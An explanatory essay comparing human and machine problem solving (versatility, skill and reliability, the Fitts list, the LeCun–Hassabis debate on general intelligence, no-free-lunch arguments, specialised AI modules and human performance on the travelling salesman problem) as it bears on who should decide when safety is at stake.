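# Human and machine problem solving compared, and who should decide when safety is at stake

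## What is being compared: versatility, skill and reliability

Researchers in psychology, engineering and artificial intelligence compare how well people and machines do on tasks that require thought. They also study how designers should divide the work between people and machines in a cockpit, a hospital ward or a chemical plant. Engineers call this division of tasks *function allocation*. Research on both subjects began in earnest in the 1950s, when the first theorem-proving programs appeared and aviation authorities had to decide which air traffic control jobs to leave to human controllers.

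A solver that can attempt any problem may still fail often at a particular task, such as flying an aircraft, and the passengers care mostly about that task. The human brain could therefore be the better general problem solver without being the better choice to have the final say where a mistake can kill. People often argue that humans should have the final say because they can attempt almost any problem, including ones nobody prepared them for, while most machines do one kind of thing. This supports the claim that humans are more versatile, but it doesn't show that they are more reliable at a given task.

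### Three measures

The argument conflates three properties of a solver, which may be a person or a machine. *Versatility* is the range of different problems a solver can take on, including problems it was not prepared for. *Peak skill* is how well a solver does on one task at its best. *Reliability* is how rarely a solver fails. It has to be stated in a unit, such as failures per decision, per mile, per flight, or per demand (an occasion on which a safeguard has to work). An *automated solver* is a program that takes a formally stated problem and returns an answer, such as a route, a proof or a prediction. The formal statement is called the *specification*, and the program cannot take into account anything the specification omits.

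Suppose two solvers, A and B, are available for four tasks on a ship. All the numbers are invented. Scores are out of 100 and give each solver's best result.

| Task | A: best score | A: failures per 1,000 | B: best score | B: failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a route | 80 | 20 | 99 | 1 |
| Read a radar picture | 95 | 30 | 90 | 5 |
| Repair an unfamiliar pump | 60 | 200 | cannot attempt | – |
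| Settle a dispute in the crew | 70 | 150 | cannot attempt | – |

A is more versatile, since it can do four tasks and B can do only two. B is more reliable at both of its tasks, and A misreads the radar six times as often as B does. Neither is ahead overall on peak skill, because B plans the better route but A, at its best, reads the radar better than B ever does.

Whether the captain should rely on A or B depends on the mix of work. Let a share *p* of the jobs be pump repairs and the rest radar readings, and count a job that B cannot attempt as a failure. Per 1,000 jobs, A then fails 30(1 − *p*) + 200*p* times and B fails 5(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* times. The narrow solver fails less often overall when *p* is below about 3 per cent, and the versatile one does when it is above. This comparison assumes that every failure does the same harm, which would not be true at sea. If the captain gave B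 the radar and A the pumps, there would be 5(1 − *p*) + 200*p* failures, fewer than with either alone. But this works only if somebody can tell the two kinds of job apart in time, and if A has not lost the skill of repairing pumps through lack of practice. Much of the disagreement about human judgement and automation is about these quantities, although people seldom write them down.

A comparison also depends on the *human benchmark*, the measured human performance with which a machine is compared. This benchmark varies with who took the test and under what conditions. The New York Times (2024) reported on a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who typed 51 words a minute on average, with a small fraction reaching 120 or more. A machine that typed 80 words a minute would be faster than the typical person but slower than an expert.

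### A general program and a list of jobs

In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, working with the RAND Corporation, created a program called the General Problem Solver. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it at the end of the following year. The program's method, means–ends analysis, separates the procedure for solving problems from the facts about any particular problem. It compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation cannot be applied yet, the program first works on the smaller goal of creating the conditions the operation requires.

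The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the program's trace on a small logic exercise, which was to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The program first found that R was on the wrong side and fixed this with a rule that swaps the halves of an "and". The left half now had an "if-then" where the target had an "or". The program tried a rule that converts between "or" and "and", but applying it required first removing the "if-then", which was the difference the rule was meant to remove. It dropped the attempt because this new goal was no easier than the one it was meant to serve. It then applied a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q produced an exact match at the program's sixteenth goal.

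Sixteen goals is a lot for an expression with three letters, and the search grows quickly as solutions get longer. If ten rules apply at every step, a five-step solution is one of 100,000 possible sequences and a twenty-step solution is one of 10²⁰. The program could limit this growth only by using information about which differences mattered, and in many problems the visible difference is a poor guide. Solving a Rubik's cube, for example, requires repeatedly breaking up a side that already looks right. The program could handle formal puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, and Ernst and Newell's 1969 book on it worked through eleven kinds of task, but it failed on practical problems of any substantial size. A person also had to write out the states, the operations and the table linking differences to operations before the program could start, so much of its versatility came from the people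 who wrote these specifications.

In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited it, and nine co-authors looked for a general way to divide responsibility "between men and machines". They listed eleven abilities, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. People appeared to be better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising and using flexible procedures, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing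 many things at once.

Most of these entries concern skill at a kind of task. Improvisation and judgement are closer to versatility, and the point about routine work is largely about reliability. The list doesn't include how often people or machines fail, so a designer who follows it literally can assign a task to a person because people are good at it, without checking how good they are.

Fitts's group knew that the list would become outdated, writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The entry on inductive reasoning has aged worst. Nobody had built a machine that could do it in 1951, and machine learning is now an industry. De Winter and Dodou recount more fundamental objections. Some critics asked why a task should be permanently assigned to a person or a machine when either could do it acceptably and the load on each changes from minute to minute.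 Others considered the list paradoxical because a machine can do any task an engineer can describe exactly, which leaves humans with whatever nobody has yet managed to describe. Fitts had made much the same point in 1962, and took it as a sign of how little psychologists understood.

The most damaging criticism of the list for safety came from Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who in 2002 attacked the idea that a machine can take over one function and leave everything else unchanged. They argued that the handover changes the person's job and creates new weaknesses, often ones the designers did not expect. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains how engineers have allocated functions, based on the simple regularity that people automate a function when the machine does it better. They add, fairly, that critics who prefer to speak of teamwork between people and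 machines do not say explicitly whether to automate a given function. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a description of history, but it does not answer Dekker and Woods's point, because a designer who automates the routine part of a job usually leaves the person with the task of watching the machine.

### What people cannot do well

People are bad at keeping watch. During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed echoes, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in equal steps, one a second, and twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular moments, it jumped twice the usual distance. The observer had to press a key at every double jump. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, observers missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour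 of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter in the later half-hours. The task had not become harder, but the observers had been doing it for longer. Supervising a machine that rarely fails is similar work, because almost nothing happens.

A second limit is how much a person can hold in mind at once. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel (1997) showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then showed them again about a second later, sometimes with one colour changed. People made almost no errors with up to three squares and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve. Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed this and many other experiments and put the capacity of *working memory*, the store that keeps information available while a person is using it, at about four items. An item can be a familiar group, so a pilot who recognises five instrument readings as one known fault has to hold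 only one item, while a novice has to hold five. Grouping therefore helps most in familiar situations and least in unfamiliar ones, where people are supposed to be most useful.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the pace of human thought and action at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister estimate how many different actions a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, and convert the result into bits. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The same typist is much slower when copying random letters. The average volunteer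 in the Finnish study, who typed 51 words a minute, produced a little over 4 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to answer the most obvious objection, that the fingers are slow and the mind is not. In this sport, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder needed about 5.5 seconds of inspection, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement to slow him down. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister concluded that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, since perception alone runs at about the same pace.

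The figure of ten bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects in half a second, with reading at 28 to 45. Some of the spread comes from differences in what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on animal communication and human speech, cites one estimate of about 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and another of about 13 for speech measured by its words. The tenfold range in the table hardly matters for Zheng and Meister's main puzzle, which is why the senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times the ten-bit figure.

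The figure's omissions matter more for a comparison with machines. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that let a body stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, makes the same point using the cube. The solver chooses which face to turn a few times a second, and the calculation counts only these choices. It omits the grip, muscle coordination, correction by touch and cube mechanics that carry out each turn. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of tying a shoelace, which involves many millions of signals from muscles, eyes and the organs of balance, yet people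 do it without attention. They attribute the contrast to evolution, which had a very long time to refine movement and perception but perhaps only 100,000 years for calculation and abstract reasoning.

So 10 bits a second is a limit on deliberate choice, and it restricts people most when they have to take in many readings and choose quickly among many courses of action. It is more restrictive because people make deliberate choices one at a time. "In practice, we can have only one thought at a time," Meister said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*. Zheng and Meister note that organisers of tournaments in the video game StarCraft have let programs compete with people only after slowing the programs to a rate of action that people can sustain.

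The low rate may be connected to versatility. A driver's eyes move between the mirrors, the road and the speedometer, and each glance serves a different small task that needs a different 10 bits. Meister suggested to The Transmitter that the billion or so neurons of the prefrontal cortex could be for switching between such tasks every few hundred milliseconds. Nobody has tested the idea properly, partly because experimenters usually have a subject repeat one task. If it is right, measuring speed on any single task will miss what the brain is good at.

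The last limit is that experts with long training can disagree widely about the same case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company whose underwriters each priced the same set of written cases. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent. The median difference was 55 per cent of the average of the two quotes, so where one underwriter asked for 9,500 dollars, another might ask for 16,700. Claims adjusters at the same company differed by 43 per cent. Two such quotes cannot both be right, even if nobody knows the correct premium, and which one the customer gets depends on which underwriter happens to be free. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, but that answer may be wrong, and consistency is only one part of reliability.

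### Limits as a source of intelligence

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that limits of the general kind seen in these results helped make human intelligence what it is. He names three: a person has limited time, has only the fixed amount of computation one brain can provide, and cannot copy the contents of one brain into another.

People have limited time, so they must learn from few examples. They could not have survived if they needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger, and a lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience. Machines can learn from far more. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths converts into more than 5,000 years of continuous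 speech. An engineer who can get more data has little reason to build a machine that learns from little data. People, with only a lifetime of experience, must rely on good prior assumptions about what the world is like.

Limited computation forces people to break problems into parts. Griffiths points out that a solver with enough computation needs no subgoals, because it can plan the whole way to the end. His example is the Rubik's cube. Computer scientists have shown that no position needs more than 20 moves, and a machine can store the shortest solutions in a gigantic table with little structure that anyone could learn. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side, and the whole method fits in a booklet. The table has much higher peak skill, measured in moves, but it works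 only for the cube, while the habit of setting subgoals also helps with other problems. Newell and Simon had built the same habit into their program.

People can copy a trained machine, but they can share what they know only through limited communication. They therefore have to teach, write things down and divide labour, which lets them build up knowledge that no one person could collect in a lifetime.

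This account persuasively explains why human intelligence has the form it does, but it doesn't fully explain where that intelligence came from, because, as Griffiths grants, the same constraints apply to all animals. A gazelle has less time to learn than a child, yet gazelles can't do algebra, so something besides these limits must explain the difference. Griffiths also reports no experiment in which removing one of the limits makes the corresponding trait disappear, though the table for the cube comes close to demonstrating this for subgoals.

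The argument does give a reason to expect that a very capable machine, built without these constraints, will reach its answers in ways that people find hard to follow. Go experts described some of the new programs' moves as alien. Griffiths thinks this is because the program chose a move that was likely to bring a small advantage many steps later, and it had no nearer purpose for the experts to find. A supervisor who has the authority to reject such a move, but can hold only four items in working memory while examining it, may have very little basis for a decision.

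## The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general

Griffiths treats human limits as one source of human intelligence. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks that similar limits show human intelligence is not general at all. He said so in December 2025 in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was wrong.

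The dispute matters for safety because it bears on whether people can cope with emergencies that nobody foresaw. If Hassabis is right, there is some reason to expect that they can. If LeCun is right, people cope with new situations only when these resemble the ones evolution and training prepared them for, and a fault in a reactor or a flight computer may not resemble those.

### The exchange of December 2025

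LeCun objects that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People think of themselves as general, which he calls an illusion. His main example was chess, where searching systematically requires following every reply to every move, and people have neither the speed nor the memory for this. He added that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

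Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The second term comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines it as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, meaning those a computer program could simulate. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he claimed that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are both approximate *Turing machines*. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. As for chess, Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented the game, and the Boeing 747, with brains that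 evolved for hunting and gathering.

The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that, a month after their dispute, both doubted that then-current language models would lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun also accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. For this reason, a contributor to the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* called the sensible version of his position a "purely terminological complaint".

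Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. In October 2026 he kept to this standard and expected AGI within two to three years, according to a Wall Street Journal interview reported in 程's (2026) *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. LeCun also cares about versatility. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes a line he borrowed from a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

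LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about what "general" means and partly about how versatile humans are. Each offered a mathematical argument on the second question.

### A replacement for general intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues developed the complaint in a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reject two common reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as walking, planning and reasoning about space. They answer that this range looks wide only because people judge it by the tasks that matter to people. The second is that people can train for any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They respond that it is no longer hard to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded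 as the greatest player ever.

They support the first answer with *Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, and some that people find hard, such as chess, are much easier for computers. The usual explanation, which Korteling and colleagues applied to tying a shoelace, is that evolution had far longer to refine movement than calculation.

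The paradox is good evidence that a task's difficulty depends on the solver. It is weaker as a general law because people chose the famous examples for their contrast. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting the weather on a given day next year is hard for both. Designers can still learn from the paradox that a machine may fail at something a professional does without effort and easily do something that took the professional years to learn.

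Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people have neither kind of intelligence, because they can't act well in every computable environment or adapt to every computable task. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which the paper calls far from obvious, their finite memory, time and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system would have this intelligence if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by a list of accomplishments, because the list of possible tasks never ends.

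Speed of learning is hard to measure. The AI researcher Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing networks practised each Atari video game for the equivalent of 38 days, while a person can usually learn one in less than an hour. That makes the person about 900 times faster. But a twenty-year-old has already spent twenty years learning how objects move, and counting that time makes the person nearly 200 times slower. Somebody also has to choose which skills to time, which brings back the problem that the list of possible skills is endless. Fast learning doesn't guarantee safety either, because a system that learns a job in a day may still do it badly once a month.

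### Counting the functions nobody can learn

The "tiny sliver" claim rests on a counting argument that LeCun had made in an August 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He described the optic nerve as about a million fibres, each active or inactive, and asked how many possible rules there are for deciding whether a pattern is present.

Each such rule is a yes/no function of binary inputs. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a function assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. Two inputs allow 16 functions, and five allow about 4.3 billion.

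A brain doesn't have enough storage to list the answers for an arbitrary function of sixty on/off inputs, such as the warning lights on a control panel. The list has 2⁶⁰ entries, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ bits. A high estimate of the number of connections in the brain is 10¹⁵, and Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated from rat tissue that one connection can store about 4.7 bits. Together these figures give about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, less than a two-hundredth of the list. A more efficient encoding wouldn't help, because a store of *M* bits has 2^*M* possible contents and so can represent at most 2^*M* different functions. To cover every function of *n* inputs, *M* has to be at least 2ⁿ.

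The arithmetic is correct, but the same bound applies to every finite computer. An exabyte of storage, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, could hold the list for 62 inputs but not for 63. Each extra input doubles the list, so a thousand times as much storage allows only about ten more inputs. The argument proves that no finite system is universal, which Hassabis had not denied, but it gives no reason to rank people above or below machines.

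Most of these functions are also useless. A function has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the full list of its answers, and there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its list. If the rule for shutting down a plant had no pattern, an operator who knew the right answer for every combination of the sixty lights except one could not work out the last. The operator would have to see every combination to learn the rule, which at one a second would take 36 billion years. Engineers don't build plants like that, and the problems people meet come from physical processes and human designs, which have regularities that a solver can exploit.

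LeCun made a better argument in the same interview, that some problems may have a strong structure that people are not equipped to perceive. Someone who measures the pressure and temperature of a gas knows almost nothing about the paths of its molecules, and LeCun suggested that those paths could be highly ordered without anybody noticing. His example is speculative, but protein folding is a real one. A protein's shape follows from its sequence and matters to medicine, and DeepMind's program AlphaFold can predict it far better than an unaided person can. Counting all possible functions cannot show how many of these blind spots matter in a cockpit, which is an empirical question.

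### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods that never examine the same point twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions.

The smallest useful example has three points and two values. Suppose a pump has three valves, *a*, *b* and *c*, and each either leaks (1) or does not (0), so there are eight functions from the valves to {0, 1}. An engineer wants to find a leaking valve in as few inspections as possible. The table compares two orders of inspection.

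| Valve *a* | Valve *b* | Valve *c* | Inspections needed in the order *a*, *b*, *c* | Inspections needed in the order *c*, *a*, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no leak to find | no leak to find |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With each order, a leak turns up at the first inspection in four cases, at the second in two and at the third in one. The four orders not shown in the table give the same counts.

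The tie depends on giving all eight cases equal weight. If valve *a* alone leaks on 90 per cent of occasions and valve *c* alone on the other 10 per cent, starting with *a* takes 1.2 inspections on average and starting with *c* takes 1.9. Suppose also that *c* carries a poison, so that each inspection made before finding a leak there does 100 units of harm, compared with one unit for a leak in *a*. The average harm is then 20 units for the engineer who starts with *a* and 0.9 for the one who starts with *c*. This reverses the ranking, although neither engineer has become better or worse at inspecting valves.

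The same sum applies to any solver, and it adds to the ship captain's comparison the harm that each failure does:

expected harm per problem = Σ (share of problems of type *i*) × (failure rate on type *i*) × (harm of a failure on type *i*)

One solver is a better general solver than another if it does at least as well on every type of problem and better on some. That is seldom true of people and machines, so "better general solver" usually has no definite meaning until somebody has said how often each type of problem arises and how much harm failing to solve it would do.

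Goldfeder and colleagues draw more from the theorem than it supports. They argue that nobody could build a system that meets a definition of AGI covering every computable task, because a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This argument assumes that the tasks count about equally. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject partly because of this argument, multiplies the score in each environment by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Complicated environments therefore count for very little. The measure does have a different practical defect, since no program can compute *K* in general.

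They also infer from the theorem that specialists win. One solver can beat another only by fitting the problems that come up better, but a good fit doesn't have to be narrow. For example, assuming that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones helps in medicine, navigation and plumbing. Only testing can show whether a specialist does better in a particular field.

The paper's own definition also needs weights for tasks. It includes tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but the paper leaves it to others to define utility, which is most of the problem in a decision about safety.

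### Unlimited time and paper

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is correct on one reading. In 1936 Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper by following rules. Someone with unlimited paper and time who made no mistakes could carry out any computer program by hand, including the best chess program.

But this is a small concession, because an ordinary computer with unlimited memory can also run any program, and so can the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few short rules. If people and machines are both universal in this sense, universality is no reason to prefer either.

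Carrying out a program also differs from discovering it. A person following a program with pencil and paper need not understand the calculation, and someone else must have written the rules. Hassabis's claim was about learning, and its strongest form is false for every computer, because E. Mark Gold showed in the 1960s that no single learning program can work out the rule behind every computable function from examples, even with an endless supply of them.

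People making safety decisions have limited time and paper. Suppose a person completes one elementary step a second and makes a slip once every thousand steps on average. A processor that does a billion steps a second would finish in one second what would take the person 32 years. The person would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps without a slip, and practically no chance of completing a million. At Zheng and Meister's rate, an operator with thirty seconds to act can make about 300 bits of deliberate choices. The important measure is how often the operator gets the answer right in that time, and nobody can deduce it from the fact that brains resemble Turing machines.

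The 747 is better evidence for Hassabis's view, because people built it with brains that had evolved for something else. It shows how versatile people are when thousands work together for years, with wind tunnels and the accumulated knowledge of earlier engineers. A pilot in an emergency has the same kind of brain but has to manage without most of those advantages.

### Two arguments that machines cannot match minds

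J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), argued that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that human minds can do something no computer can. The theorem covers any consistent system of axioms and rules that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a computer can apply mechanically. For each such system, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". The system cannot prove the statement, but Lucas and Penrose hold that a mathematician can see that it is true, and they conclude that the mathematician's mind cannot be any such system. Hilary Putnam had already given the main reply in 1960. The mathematician can show only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. Nobody has a general way of seeing whether a complicated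 system is consistent, and experts have been wrong about it. Gottlob Frege, for example, published axioms for arithmetic in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction. Even a successful version of the argument would concern an ideal mathematician, so a designer could not use it to estimate how often an operator misreads a gauge.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that a machine with human-like thought may be possible in principle, but argue that engineers cannot get one by training on human data. They define the engineers' task as using samples of situations, and of what people did in them, to find a program of limited size that behaves as people do noticeably more often than chance. They prove that a practical method for always doing this would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are *intractable*,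 meaning that the work required grows explosively with the size of the problem. Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. Human behaviour has its own regularities, and a particular learning system may have built-in tendencies that suit them. The counting argument has a similar gap, since a task can be manageable in the cases that arise even if it is hopeless across all possible cases. The theorem is also about imitating people in general, which a machine that warns pilots of a collision does not need to do.

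### Generality as a matter of degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, defend the idea of general intelligence without claiming that anyone has it completely. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, written for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a falcon that dives at 240 miles an hour with a sperm whale that dives miles below the surface of the sea. Each would die in the other's place, yet people have flown faster and dived deeper than either in vehicles they designed. The chess computer Deep Blue could not play checkers, while variants of the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo also mastered chess and Atari games. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat generality as a matter of degree and judge it by how much a solver can learn. They admit that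 nobody has a formal theory for measuring generality.

This ordering is clear when one solver can attempt everything another can and more. A person can play chess, although not well, and can also go out and buy milk, while Deep Blue could only play chess. People win this comparison against nearly every narrow machine, and it needs no weights because it ignores how often each solver fails. That omission matters in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. Alice, who is new in town, memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies the map. Beth can drive anywhere, but Alice may be faster on her own routes. A hospital that needed a driver for one of those routes should probably hire Alice, unless the road is often closed.

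Korteling and colleagues see human intelligence as one of many possible kinds of general intelligence, and a poor standard for judging the others. The brain has biological constraints, such as slow signals, that a digital machine does not have. For now, they expect combinations of people and narrow systems to matter most. Their practical question is therefore which decisions are safe to leave to a machine, and under what conditions.

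Togelius has a similar view. He pictures each kind of intelligence as an arrow with a direction and a length, so progress along one arrow may bring little progress along another. He concludes that machines will never surpass human intelligence as such, because their arrows will always point in different directions. This doesn't follow, because an arrow can point in a different direction and still reach further on every ability that matters for a given job.

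He is more persuasive when he says that people feel general because they have built a world that fits their abilities. People designed road signs, cockpits and control rooms for other people to use, which affects the shares in the sum above, since people can handle many of the problems that arise in such places. They have a real advantage there, but it may not carry over to an accident in which several systems fail at once, in a combination for which nobody designed a display or wrote a procedure.

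### The case for specialised machines

If no solver is best at everything, designers might do better to build narrow machines deliberately. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) recommend this in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, partly for safety reasons. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, regardless of its internal complexity. A program with trillions of parameters is therefore specialised if it only offers recommendations. They accept that extreme specialisation harms human workers, who get bored and lose motivation, but they see no such objection to specialising a program.

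Their most useful argument for engineers concerns *modules*, the parts of a system that each have a narrow, stated job. An engineer can test a module separately and can sometimes prove that it meets its specification. SHA-256, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, does only this, and researchers have been able to study it thoroughly over many years. A narrow module also needs few permissions. An AI model without access to the internet or stored files can do less damage if it is faulty or an attacker takes control of it.

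El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that general models are harder to protect because their developers train them on text from all over the web, where planted and private material is difficult to find and remove. A model that accepts long inputs of any kind also gives attackers more ways to get around its restrictions.

Stein's paradox is a statistical argument for the other side. It shows that estimating three or more unrelated quantities together can give a lower total error, on average, than estimating each one separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that pooling the data can take more computation, and that false data from one source can then spoil all the estimates. Safety engineers have a further reason for caution, because the estimate of any one quantity can get worse even when the total error falls. Pooling could improve the average across a plant but worsen the estimate of the pressure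 in the one vessel an engineer is worried about.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also appeal to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, by which a party that is worse at everything can still add to total output by concentrating on what it does least badly. This is a good reason to keep people working alongside better machines, but it gives little support for letting them overrule the machines. The theory assumes that the better party's time is scarce, whereas a program that can check a route in a thousandth of a second has time to check all of them.

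The case for narrow machines depends on good specifications. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want designers to state precisely what a module does well and what it cannot do safely, but they concede that this is hard for systems that learn from data. They also warn that a tool too closely adapted to one setting may not work outside it, and compare this to a deer whose antlers have grown too heavy. A narrow machine is easier to trust while the situation stays within its specification, but somebody or something has to notice when it no longer does. Designers often give that job to a person, although Mackworth's observers got worse at this kind of watching within half an hour.

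## Chess and route planning: problems that reward search

In route planning and chess, engineers can write an exact specification for a narrow machine. Both problems also reward *search*, which means generating possible answers and comparing them. A route planner can prove that no better answer exists, while a chess program can do this only in special positions.

The *travelling salesman problem* asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. With *n* cities and a fixed start, the other cities can be visited in (*n* − 1)! different orders, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. A tour has the same length in both directions, which leaves (*n* − 1)!/2 different tours. That is 181,440 for 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. A program that measured a billion tours a second would finish almost at once for 10 cities, but would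 need nearly two years for 20 and about 400,000 years for 24.

### Drawing a tour by eye

People find short tours surprisingly well. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000), in *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, describe two experiments from 1996 in which people had up to five minutes to draw each tour. In one, 45 people drew tours of 10 cities that were on average 3.8 per cent longer than the shortest possible. In the other, 20 people drew tours of 20 cities that were on average 6.3 per cent longer. The simple rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city produced tours that were on average 6.0 per cent longer than the shortest for 10 cities and 11.5 per cent longer for 20.

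In 2006 Dry, Lee and colleagues tested much larger maps in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*. Forty people each drew twelve tours, of 10 to 120 cities, with no time limit. The average excess length of their tours levelled off at about 11 per cent once a map had more than 70 cities. The true excess may be a little higher, because the comparison tours came from an approximate program and were not necessarily the shortest.

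The time people took rose almost in a straight line, by about 1.7 seconds for each extra city. On the fitted line, a 10-city tour takes 23 seconds and a 120-city tour about three and a half minutes. Some of that time is spent moving the mouse, so Dry and colleagues also timed five people who only traced finished tours. Subtracting the tracing time left about 1.1 seconds of decision time per city. Between 10 and 120 cities, the number of possible tours grows from 181,440 to nearly 3 × 10¹⁹⁶, so people can't be examining more than a tiny fraction of them.

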